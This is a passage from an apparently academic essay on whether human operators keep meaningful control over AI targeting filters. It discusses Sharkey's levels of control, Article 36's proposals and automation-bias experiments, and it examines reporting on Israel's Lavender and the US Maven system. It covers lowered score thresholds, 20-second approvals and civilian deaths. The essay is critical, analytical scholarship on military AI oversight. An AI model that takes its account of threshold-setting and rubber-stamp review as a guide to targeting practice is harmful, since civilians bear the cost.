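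But the difference between a list and a nomination can depend on the threshold. If a filter scores five vehicles at 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.92, a threshold of 0.7 gives the operator five candidates to choose among, while a threshold of 0.9 gives the operator one to accept or reject. Raising the threshold therefore drops the system from a level that Sharkey might accept to one that Sharkey rules out, even if the operator's orders, screen and training stay the same. Because a designer can decide which level of control the operator has, perhaps without realising it, the example supports the relocation claim, at least on its weak reading.

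A long list doesn't guarantee level 2 either. "Chooses which to attack" suggests a commander with one missile and five possible targets, who has to compare them. But an army with plenty of missiles may want to strike every lawful target it can find. An operator with 585 candidates then makes 585 separate yes-or-no decisions, each of which looks like level 3, rather than choosing among them. Ranking the list can also turn level 2 into level 3. Sharkey warns that operators without enough time and attention may simply accept the target at the top, and if they nearly always do, the program is in effect nominating the target.

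The five conditions are a better guide here than the levels. An analyst who receives one nominated building, spends two days on it with fresh video and reports from people nearby, and can cancel the strike until the last minute is formally at level 3 but comes close to meeting all five conditions. An analyst with a list of fifty targets and twenty seconds for each is formally at level 2 but fails the conditions because the time is too short. Sharkey would be right to condemn level 3 in all circumstances if the first analyst were about as prone to automation bias as the second. That seems unlikely, but settling it would take more evidence than one experiment with a missile interface.

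### What the levels leave out

Each level describes what happens from the time a target appears until the attack, but none covers how the program chose which targets to propose. Two armies would both be at level 2 if their operators deliberated carefully over a list of targets, even if one army's list was drawn from a single source and the other's from many.

Level 1 has the same gap. Suppose a commander studies a digital map for an hour, then picks a target without any suggestion from software. Software made the map from drone video, marking what looked like gun positions and leaving out a clinic because it had no class for clinics. The attack appears to be at level 1, the ideal, because no program listed or selected a target, but software had already filtered the information the commander used to judge where the enemy was and who else was there.

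In the Barisha strike, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle and the ground commander decided to attack it. This strike is hard to place for a similar reason. Sharkey doesn't define what counts as a program selecting a target, so the strike was at level 3 if picking the vehicle out of the video counts, but at level 1 if the software only detected an object and the commander then deliberated about it.

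Critics of an older ten-level scale of automation proposed dividing an automated task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine may do nearly all the work at one stage and none at another. Sharkey's levels mainly concern the last two stages, whereas a targeting filter acquires and analyses information. An army could automate the first two stages almost completely and still appear to be at Sharkey's level 1 or 2.

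DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects more generally to asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. DiNapoli thinks the important question is how people keep control over a process or system, and how much, and wants the US Department of Defense to stop assessing AI by the human's position relative to a decision. Sharkey's scale is better than the loop vocabulary because it separates several different things a human in the loop might be doing, but it still ranks systems by what the human does at the moment of decision.

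Sharkey could reply that level 1 already requires full contextual and situational awareness of the target area. A commander who doesn't know about the clinic lacks that awareness, so the attack that relied on the digital map only looked like level 1. On this view, the scale doesn't need another level for filters, and armies just have to take the awareness condition seriously.

This is a good reply for false candidates. Someone who knows what surrounds a building and who goes in and out of it will notice that the filter has mistaken a bakery for a barracks, no matter who set the filter or how badly they set it.

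The condition works less well for misses, because it concerns the target area of a specific attack. A commander could know everything about one street and still not know that the filter had discarded a weapons store ten kilometres away, which the army could have hit instead at much less risk to civilians.

The condition also requires "full" awareness, which no commander has ever had. Taken literally, it would forbid attacks that armies planned with paper maps and scouts' reports. If "full" means "enough", somebody has to decide how much is enough and from which sources. The operator can't judge this well because, as Sharkey points out, people don't notice the evidence they lack. In practice, the army would have to supply information that doesn't pass through the filter, and the operator usually doesn't decide whether to fund that. So the demand for awareness may well cover the problem, but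 whether an operator can meet it depends partly on people higher up, roughly as the weak reading of the relocation claim predicts.

### Varying the level with the mission

Sharkey judges each level the same way for a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone over a crowded city. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, keep the five levels with slight changes but let the required level depend on the mission and setting.

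They start from three purposes of human control. A person has to be able to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, someone has to be answerable if an attack breaks the law, and decisions about people's lives have to come from a moral agent, which a machine isn't. In their view, an operator who can't serve these purposes has only perfunctory control, whatever the formal procedure.

Amoroso and Tamburrini require level 1 or 2 by default. Less human control needs an internationally agreed exception, written as an if–then rule. The "if" part covers the mission (attack or defence, planned targets or targets of opportunity, people or unoccupied equipment), the location (above all, whether civilians are present) and how the system works. The "then" part names the level. For example, their version of level 4, in which a human supervises the system and can override it, may be enough for systems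 that only defend an occupied base or vehicle against incoming shells and missiles, such as the American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome. Level 3 may be enough on the high seas or in a desert, if a human confirms that there are no civilians. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

Under these rules, most targeting filters would need a high level of human control. Most modern filters learn from examples, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat learned decision-making as a strong reason to require level 1 or 2 because it can make a system less predictable.

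They also allow level 3 for planned attacks on known targets. They reason that humans chose those targets at the planning stage, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. This reasoning is weaker when a filter has done much of the planning. Suppose software nominated the targets a week ago and an officer approved them in bulk, assuming that someone would check each one before the strike. On the day, the operator checks only for changes, assuming that someone chose the targets carefully the week before. Each stage seems acceptable because people assume the careful check happened at the other.

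The Dutch government has advocated a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, before anyone launches the weapon. This resembles the relocation claim, except that its supporters offer it as a defence. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a wider loop may have some use against known and mapped targets, but they think it is largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. They also think it is dangerous among civilians, because the state owes those civilians care during the attack but has given up its means of influencing what happens to them.

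The same objection applies with more force to designers, because the person who sets a filter's threshold, unlike a planner, usually has no particular operation in mind. If planning isn't enough for meaningful control, setting a threshold can't be either. The relocation claim could still be true, since it is about where control has gone, but an army can't answer it by saying that its engineers were careful.

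Designers still have duties on this account. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have access to the information behind a proposal in a form people can understand (interpretability), and they want the system to explain why it proposes a target (explainability). A label reading "military truck, 0.92" provides neither, while the video and the features that raised the score would provide some of both. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these requirements at the time of writing, and conclude that weapon systems that fail them are incompatible with meaningful human control.

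Both requirements should help operators catch false candidates but not misses, since the software explains only what it proposes.

### Article 36's premises and elements

Article 36's 2016 paper on meaningful human control starts from two premises and does not rank systems. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Article 36 therefore calls for substantial human control and leaves states to negotiate how much control that requires.

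Article 36's earlier memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), describes a person who presses a button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person nearly meets the conditions of the sufficiency claim, since nothing happens without their consent and they could refuse every time. But they have no reason to refuse on one occasion rather than another, so it would be strange to say that they control who gets attacked. Anyone who defends operator review as sufficient therefore has to add a requirement about what the operator knows.

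The 2016 paper proposes four elements that add up to control:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and transparent enough for practical users to understand how it works;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

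Only judgement and action are mainly up to the operator. Designers determine how predictable and transparent a filter is, and much of the information comes from other people and systems. So if Article 36 is right, good design is part of what gives an operator control, whereas the relocation claim treats control as something designers gain as operators lose it. An engineer who documents what a filter confuses with a rocket launcher influences every later review and also gives the operator more control.

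Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), an early paper on British policy, already asked that operators and planners have information on why any specific object "has been suggested as a target", which is what an operator needs to know about a filter's proposals. It also points out that a human will always set certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not sufficient human control. So Article 36, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, wouldn't accept a designer's settings as a substitute for an operator's judgement.

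Article 36 also asks for control over individual attacks, though it accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. In 2016 it worried that automation would lead armies to stretch the idea of "an attack" over ever larger areas and longer periods, until a single legal judgement covered what used to require many. Filtered lists create a similar temptation, because an officer can review a list of forty candidates and approve them all with one signature without judging any of them individually.

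In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 divide human control into layers before, during and after the use of force. Design, purchasing and training belong to the first layer. Roff and Moyes still insist on control at the tactical level, where people make judgements about particular attacks, and they say that pointing to a human higher up who gave general orders does not satisfy this requirement. By the same reasoning, pointing to an engineer would not satisfy it either.

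In its 2016 paper, Article 36 calls for accountability to extend beyond the commander to "the wider system that produces and maintains the technology" and to whoever supplies information on the context and the outcomes sought. For a filter, that could include the vendor, the labellers and the officer who chose the data sources. Article 36 accepts that information may come from many human and technical systems, but requires it to come together at some point where a person can make an informed judgement. An investigation would probably start with that person, but might find somebody else at fault.

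A party can be accountable for a result without controlling it. A company that makes faulty brakes may be to blame for a crash even though it wasn't driving the car. The demand for wider accountability is therefore compatible with the view that the operator controls the attack. But it does count against any version of the sufficiency claim that says no further inquiry is needed once the operator has signed.

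The four elements cover the right things but are weak as a test. Article 36 acknowledges that each element needs its own standard of sufficiency, but sets no minimum for any of them. Two people could therefore apply the elements to the same targeting cell and reach different verdicts. Sharkey's levels give clear verdicts, though these sometimes seem wrong.

### Force against a "what"

In its 2019 discussion paper, Article 36 tried to say more exactly what autonomous weapons have in common. It distinguished applying force to a "where and when" from applying force to a "what".

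Guns, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs apply force at a specific place and time. A commander believes the target will be there then and decides to strike. The weapon needs no description of the target, which can be anything with a location. Mistakes happen, for instance when the intelligence is wrong, but a human has still chosen the place and time.

Naval mines, some anti-tank munitions and missile-defence systems use sensors to monitor an area for a period of time, and apply force when the sensor data match a stored pattern. The commander doesn't know exactly where or when that will happen. Every weapon of this kind needs a target profile, which is the set of conditions under which it applies force.

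Article 36 also notes a category in between. With some guided missiles, a person selects a particular radar signal and the missile follows it. The place and time of impact aren't set in advance, but a person has chosen the specific target.

A profile is only an approximation of what its designers intended to target. Many anti-vehicle mines use a pressure of about 150 kg as a proxy for a vehicle, but Article 36 cites research at Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can quite easily exceed it. The designers didn't intend to target children, but the threshold they chose doesn't always separate vehicles from people.

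Decision-support systems use profiles too. The 2019 paper mentions in a note a US Army weapon station whose software searches the view for known target profiles and highlights them for "instant evaluation by the shooter". In such systems, a profile serves some of the same functions as in a mine, but not all.

Mines and targeting filters sort objects in the same way. For both, designers turn an idea such as "enemy tank" into a pattern of data before anyone knows which objects will match it. The pattern fits the idea imperfectly, and both systems exclude objects that don't match it. A truck that a mine ignores or a filter discards is safe from that system, and the system's user doesn't see it.

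A match triggers a mine, but in a decision-support system it only adds an entry to a list. If the operator approves the entry, an aircraft then attacks a particular place at a particular time, just as it would if a scout had reported the target. The proposals in the 2019 paper concern systems that apply force without a person assessing the sensor data, so they don't cover this case.

That exemption assumes a real assessment, which matters because it takes the place of the limits armies put on profiles elsewhere. Article 36's 2013 memo describes an artillery shell that searches for the heat of vehicle engines. A commander sets the search area shortly before launch, and the shell searches only briefly. These limits let the commander work out what else might match the profile, such as a tractor or a school bus. A targeting filter can run over an entire city for months, and nobody needs to know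 in advance everything that might match because an operator will check each match as it comes up.

This exchange of one safeguard for another is reasonable if the operator checks. If the operator only presses the button, the army has neither safeguard, and its filter is under less control than the shell. This is the most serious version of the worry about decision-support systems that armies use as *de facto* autonomous weapons.

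Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) supports treating such a case as an autonomous weapon. It defines these weapons by how human decisions relate to a process rather than by hardware. The same armed drone is part of an autonomous weapon when a separate computer and sensor system directs its fire, but not when an operator directs it against a specific target. Under that definition, a decision-support system could become an autonomous weapon, with no change to its software, if its operator stops exercising judgement.

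In 2019 Article 36 also suggested a ban on profiles that represent people. It argued partly that reducing people to data points, and then killing or injuring them on that basis, dehumanises them. An operator's approval doesn't obviously remove this objection, because a risk score built from someone's phone records reduces them to data whether or not a human later approves the target. Article 36 also objected that no human evaluates the person before the weapon strikes, which a careful operator's review would address. Both objections applied to the weapons discussed in the 2019 paper, so Article 36 didn't have to choose between them.

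### The 2026 call to halt AI target recommendations

In March 2026 Article 36 addressed decision-support systems directly. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They want these rules to prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, recognise people's right to refuse the use of their personal data in these systems, and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

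CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare* reports that more than 200 human rights groups and advocates issued a joint statement in June, arguing that "human in the loop" mechanisms cannot prevent the lethal consequences of AI-accelerated targeting. The text that Amnesty International (2026) published asks technology companies as well as states to halt the supply of AI for the military "kill chain", including decision-support and target-generation systems.

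The March call is hard to reconcile with the claim that careful review is enough. If it were, the natural demand would be for slower review and more analysts. Guyot and Moyes object to biased datasets, mass surveillance and labelling people socially for the purposes of violence, all of which happen before an operator sees a candidate target. They also complain of more attacks "with scant human evaluation", which better review might cure, though they give no figures or cases. The right they propose over personal data would also take effect before review, when data sources are chosen. It's hard to imagine an intelligence service honouring an opt-out from an enemy fighter, but a company that holds the data could refuse to supply it, and Guyot and Moyes want the law to require companies to protect the right.

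Guyot and Moyes fear for legal frameworks built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making", but they never suggest that engineers now have those moments, so they stop short of the strong relocation claim. Their worry is closer to the possibility that operators lose control without anyone else gaining it.

What the proposed rules would forbid depends on what it means for AI to be the "primary basis" of a decision. Suppose software picks a vehicle out of hours of video, and analysts then spend a day establishing from other sources that it carries rockets. The software is the reason anyone looked at the vehicle, but it supplies little of the evidence for attacking it. If "basis" means evidence, the rules would allow the attack, and the sufficiency claim would survive in a stricter form, in which the operator needs independent grounds for each approval. If "basis" means whatever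 drew attention to the vehicle, the rules would forbid the attack however good the later checks were. Someone who reads the phrase that way has already accepted the main premise of the relocation claim, that choosing whom to consider is part of deciding whom to attack. Guyot and Moyes don't say which they mean, but a halt to all AI target recommendations, including those that analysts later verify, fits the second reading better.

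## What experiments show about operator review

Operator review keeps control with the operator only if it changes what happens when the filter is wrong. Experimenters can test whether it does because they know the right answers and can deliberately give people bad advice.

People who cite these experiments often conflate three questions: whether reviewers reject false candidates, whether they look beyond the list for something the filter missed, and whether more time or an independent source helps. Most of the evidence is about the first question.

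### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much a computer should help with that decision. Sharkey cites this work against level 3.

The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. They had about 90 minutes of training and then had to pass a quiz, which six others failed. Each student received a printed table of missiles and targets and had to circle the missile to send to a newly discovered target. They did this twice, once with the table alone and once with icons that ranked three possible missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer's formula couldn't use a piece of intelligence that the students had.

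Students decided faster with the ranking. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from their accuracy without it, but they made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). The paper gives no percentages, so it's hard to say how large the effect was. Cummings and Guerlain warn that their test doesn't establish cause and effect. Students with the wrong ranking had to consider an extra fact, which might have made the problem harder even without the icons.

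The experiment also differs from filtered targeting. Somebody else had already chosen the target, so the students decided which missile to use, not whether to attack. They had several ranked options, which is closer to Sharkey's level 2 than to the single nomination at level 3.

To counter automation bias, Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from their next prototype, but the software still filtered out missiles that could not hit the new target. They expected up to 128 missiles in one strike, too many for a controller to check by hand. Such a filter seems fine when it applies a fixed rule, such as whether a missile has enough fuel, but a filter that identifies which vehicles look like rocket launchers would be harder to defend.

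### Rejecting bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with ten or seven seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

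People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

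But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. About half of the advice was right, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to advice. They also deferred to people as well as machines. When the adviser was described as well tested, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI.

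*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors more directly, and with future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. The paper compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. It measured how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question. Cadets did so in 8.3% of rounds with wrong AI advice and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and background and beliefs about AI.

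This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

It's less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, but they didn't test this. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took part three years earlier, in 2022, before chatbots became common.

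Wrong recommendations would survive review even more often than 8.3% of the time. Suppose a cadet identifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy, and the AI then makes the same mistake. The cadet has no reason to switch, so the study doesn't count this as automation bias, but the wrong identification still stands. The table gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, assuming that people's first answers in the test rounds were as accurate as in practice.

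| When the AI's advice was wrong | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already wrong (assumed from practice) | 23% | 48% |
| First answer right, then abandoned | 8% | 18% |
| Final answer wrong | 31% | 66% |

On this estimate, cadets would let about three in ten wrong recommendations stand, roughly three times the approval rate for false candidates in the earlier worked example. The true figure could well be higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Cadets would make most of these errors on their own, not because they trusted the AI, so an army that wanted to reduce them should probably teach aircraft recognition before scepticism about software. The estimate counts both friendly aircraft mistaken for enemies and enemy aircraft mistaken for friendly ones, but only the first error resembles approving a false candidate.

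Reviewers can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which implies about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper's percentages for cadets are out of 516, close to that total, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

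The danger is real even if that figure isn't a good measure of it. Letting operators overrule a filter protects civilians only if they do so in the right cases. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

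Studies of pilots also cast doubt on whether training and experience are enough. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with a computer's advice than without it when the advice was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

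### Going outside the list

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the software gave no alert. An operator who never looks for a target that the filter missed makes an error of omission. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure whether operators look for missed targets, because every aircraft appeared on the screen, with or without advice.

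Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, came closer by testing whether people do better when they are free to choose answers outside a machine-made list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted blurry pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects into 16 categories. People working alone chose the right category 76% of the time, while the software's top choice was right about 85% of the time.

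The software narrowed the 16 categories to a shorter list for each picture. In the strict version of the experiment, people had to choose from that list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any category. People were more accurate under the strict version at every competitive setting of the software, even though that version prevented them from answering correctly when the list left out the right category.

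Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting answers in the lenient version. There were fewer cases where people found a right answer the software had left out than cases where they answered wrongly even though the software had included the right answer. This explanation is incomplete, because some people in the second group presumably chose a wrong answer from the list, which they could also have done in the strict version. Still, the overall result holds, and it counts against adding an "Other" button as a simple remedy for bad filters, since the button helps only people who can tell when the list is wrong.

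The experiment provides less evidence about whether operators can recover targets that a filter missed. Its software shortened the list of names for a picture that participants could still see, whereas a targeting filter removes the picture itself. Clicking "Other" was like looking at a candidate labelled "military truck or rocket launcher" and deciding that it's a tractor. Participants didn't have to find a real launcher that a filter had discarded.

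The result also does not support forcing operators to choose from a list of targets, because every picture had a right answer among the 16 categories, while a list of targets may contain nothing that an army can lawfully attack.

The experiment also favoured the software in other ways. Nobody tried to fool it, as an enemy would by disguising a launcher as a lorry. The researchers could also work out which list length gave the best results because they knew the right category for every picture, which an army rarely does.

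Restriction caused some errors even in these favourable conditions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, which used the same collection of pictures, estimates that every setting that withheld any categories led people to miss some answers they would have got right alone. At the settings with the highest average accuracy, this happened in more than 1% of cases.

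*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tested a strict rule in a game where 1,600 participants tried to contain a forest fire on a grid by putting out one burning square at a time. Software greyed out the squares it rated poorly, and players couldn't choose them. At the best setting, players scored about 30% better than people without the software, based on how many squares caught fire. They also scored about 2% better than the software playing alone, although the software played much better than unaided people. So people can still contribute something useful when software narrows their choices.

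No version of the game let players override the software, so the experiment can't show whether overriding it would have helped them. Players could also see the greyed-out squares, so they knew what the software had ruled out, which an operator with a filtered list usually doesn't know.

### More time and independent sources

These experiments provide little evidence that operators catch more errors when they have more time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds people had less time and the pictures also hid more of the aircraft. Either difference could explain the extra switching.

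Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied time pressure more directly in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, using a missile-planning task. People under time pressure used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. This suggests that hurried planners rely more on software. An army can't infer from this result how many more false candidates its analysts would catch if they had ten minutes per candidate instead of twenty seconds.

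The evidence on independent sources is mixed. In the Tomahawk experiment, students made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong, even though they had the intelligence that contradicted it. Giving operators a second source evidently doesn't guarantee that they will use it well.

In the easier aircraft rounds, however, people could work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide, without trusting the adviser, and cadets mostly kept their correct answers. But neither experiment compared people who had an independent source with people who didn't. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. The review also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations from the software may increase misplaced trust, especially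 among people who know little about AI.

This gives some support to the proposed American requirement that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. It also suggests that the order of work matters. A commander who reads the second source only to confirm the target may do no better than the students did.

### The best case for review, and the distance to a strike

The easier aircraft rounds provided favourable conditions for review. Reviewers had practised the task and had enough evidence to settle the question. They gave an answer before seeing the advice, and they knew something about how well tested the adviser was. Under these conditions, cadets gave up few right answers when the AI was wrong. If an army could reproduce those conditions, operator review would prevent many wrongful attacks, whoever had set the filter.

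Everyone in the experiments could see the picture and answered before seeing the advice, so the results don't show which of these conditions mattered most. With a filter, the operator usually sees the label first, because it arrives attached to the candidate. An army could hide the label until the operator had written down what was in the video. The operator would still know that the filter had selected the item, unless the army mixed in some items that the filter had discarded.

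Giving operators enough evidence to settle the question may be harder. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their error analysis because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. Much real targeting is probably more like those rounds. Video can show that a man is driving a truck, but it often can't show whether he is a fighter or a farm worker.

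The frequency of bad advice also matters. AI advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and the whole survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes. An operator may work with the same system for months and find it consistently right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a filter could therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors, and a review rate measured in the first week wouldn't reliably predict the rate in the sixth month.

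The cadets took a survey in which mistakes harmed no one, and they received a small course bonus for finishing, whatever their score. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, so operators might take more care over a real strike. But wariness of an algorithm helps only when the algorithm is wrong, and the crew of the *Vincennes* made their mistake despite having every reason to be careful. Fear and exhaustion could make operators either more deferential to a filter or more inclined to trust a mistaken hunch, and a survey with pictures of aircraft can't show which.

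The participants also worked alone, without a superior pressing them for more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could, through its standard procedures, instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who approved a false candidate under such an instruction would be following orders, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the procedure. Even a good score on a laboratory test of that operator's judgement wouldn't predict what happened on the job.

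## Who sets the filter in practice: Lavender, Maven and the Minab school strike

In the laboratory, researchers chose how often the software would be wrong and what reviewers would know about it, and they published those choices, which armies at war do not do. Outsiders learn who sets the armies' filters mostly from officers who spoke to reporters anonymously, companies defending their products, and leaks about unfinished investigations. Still, the reporting on Israel's Lavender and America's Maven fairly consistently suggests that military officers and intelligence officials made most of the important choices. Software engineers appear in it less often than the relocation claim implies.

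### Lavender: who counted as a militant

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first detailed account of the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. The article appeared in the Israeli magazine +972 and relies on six intelligence officers, identified only by initials. The officers said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

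The military's data scientists trained Lavender on data about known members of these groups, so someone had to decide who counted as a known member. An officer who had worked with the training team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble. The officer objected that this taught the software to give high scores to people who communicate the way civilians do.

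This is a choice of class, and an operator would have struggled to notice it, because a high score next to a man's name doesn't show that the system's definition of a militant was based partly on the phone habits of rescue workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that 90% had a connection with Hamas, and the army then authorised wide use of the system. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 would have had no such connection.

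What the checkers counted as correct matters more than the size of the sample. With 300 people, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. But a civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll does have a connection with Hamas, so a checker who used the same loose definition as the training team would have agreed with the software. It isn't clear which definition the checkers used. A connection with Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a person the army may lawfully attack, so the share of false candidates could have been well above 10%.

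### Who moved Lavender's threshold

The 90% figure describes the people Lavender had marked at the time of the check, and officers later changed who was marked. One of these officers, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets above the usual score, they attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors were shouting at them to bring more targets. B. also said that the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

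Lowering a threshold tends to add false candidates faster than real ones when civilians far outnumber militants, as the earlier worked example showed. Lavender's accuracy was probably therefore below 90% on the days when commanders most wanted targets.

Anyone who moves a threshold is acting as a designer, but B.'s designers were intelligence officers, and the pressure on them came from their own chain of command. So in practice commanders chose the threshold, or at least forced the choice. Unlike a distant engineer, an officer who lowers the threshold because there aren't enough targets for that night knows what will follow, and can raise it again the next day. The officer still doesn't know which people the new threshold will add, but comes closer to the foresight that the strong relocation claim requires than any vendor's engineer is likely to.

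The army used separate software to track marked people and send an alert when they were at home. Some officers added names to it themselves. One told Abraham of adding about 1,200 people on their own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The officer later considered it a serious decision and said that nobody at a high level had made it.

### What Lavender's operators checked

Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers could check a target's sex by listening to a recording of the person's voice.

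The check can't catch any man whom Lavender marked by mistake, so the approval rate for male false candidates, *a* in the earlier arithmetic, would have been close to 1. Abraham's sources said the known errors included militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or a working week for five officers. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. Officers could review a name in 20 seconds because the army had given blanket approval to use the lists and didn't require anyone to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. Whoever gave that approval reduced the operators' control far more than Lavender's software did.

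### The denial and the strength of the evidence

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law.

The directives are compatible with Abraham's account, because commanders could have waived them or officers could have ignored them. The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to reconcile with other evidence. A week after the article, the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The speaker said the unit had used machine learning during the 2021 fighting in Gaza to rank people by applying what it knew about known members of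 armed groups, and had set a threshold to identify unknown members. The speaker also said that people made the final decisions. The talk was about an earlier conflict, so it can't confirm what officers did in late 2023, but it shows that the unit was building this kind of filter.

Six insiders agree on the outline, which is decent evidence for it. The two details that bear most on who controlled the attacks have much weaker support. The account of the training data comes from one officer, and the account of the lowered threshold comes largely from B. Both accounts are plausible and specific, but neither has a document to support it.

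### Maven's workflow and settings

Maven refers to two things that work together. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trains computer-vision models on drone video and other imagery. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines the models' detections with other intelligence in one program that staff use to plan strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation published by the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the training as a joint effort by several defence contractors that the Pentagon initially led. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it.

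Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Smart System combines satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other feeds with material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. The system can suggest targets and help staff decide how to attack them, including the munitions and fuel needed. Users put a strike together by clicking and dragging, and work that took hours or days now takes minutes. People still review the result before a commander approves it. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the system in the Iran war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

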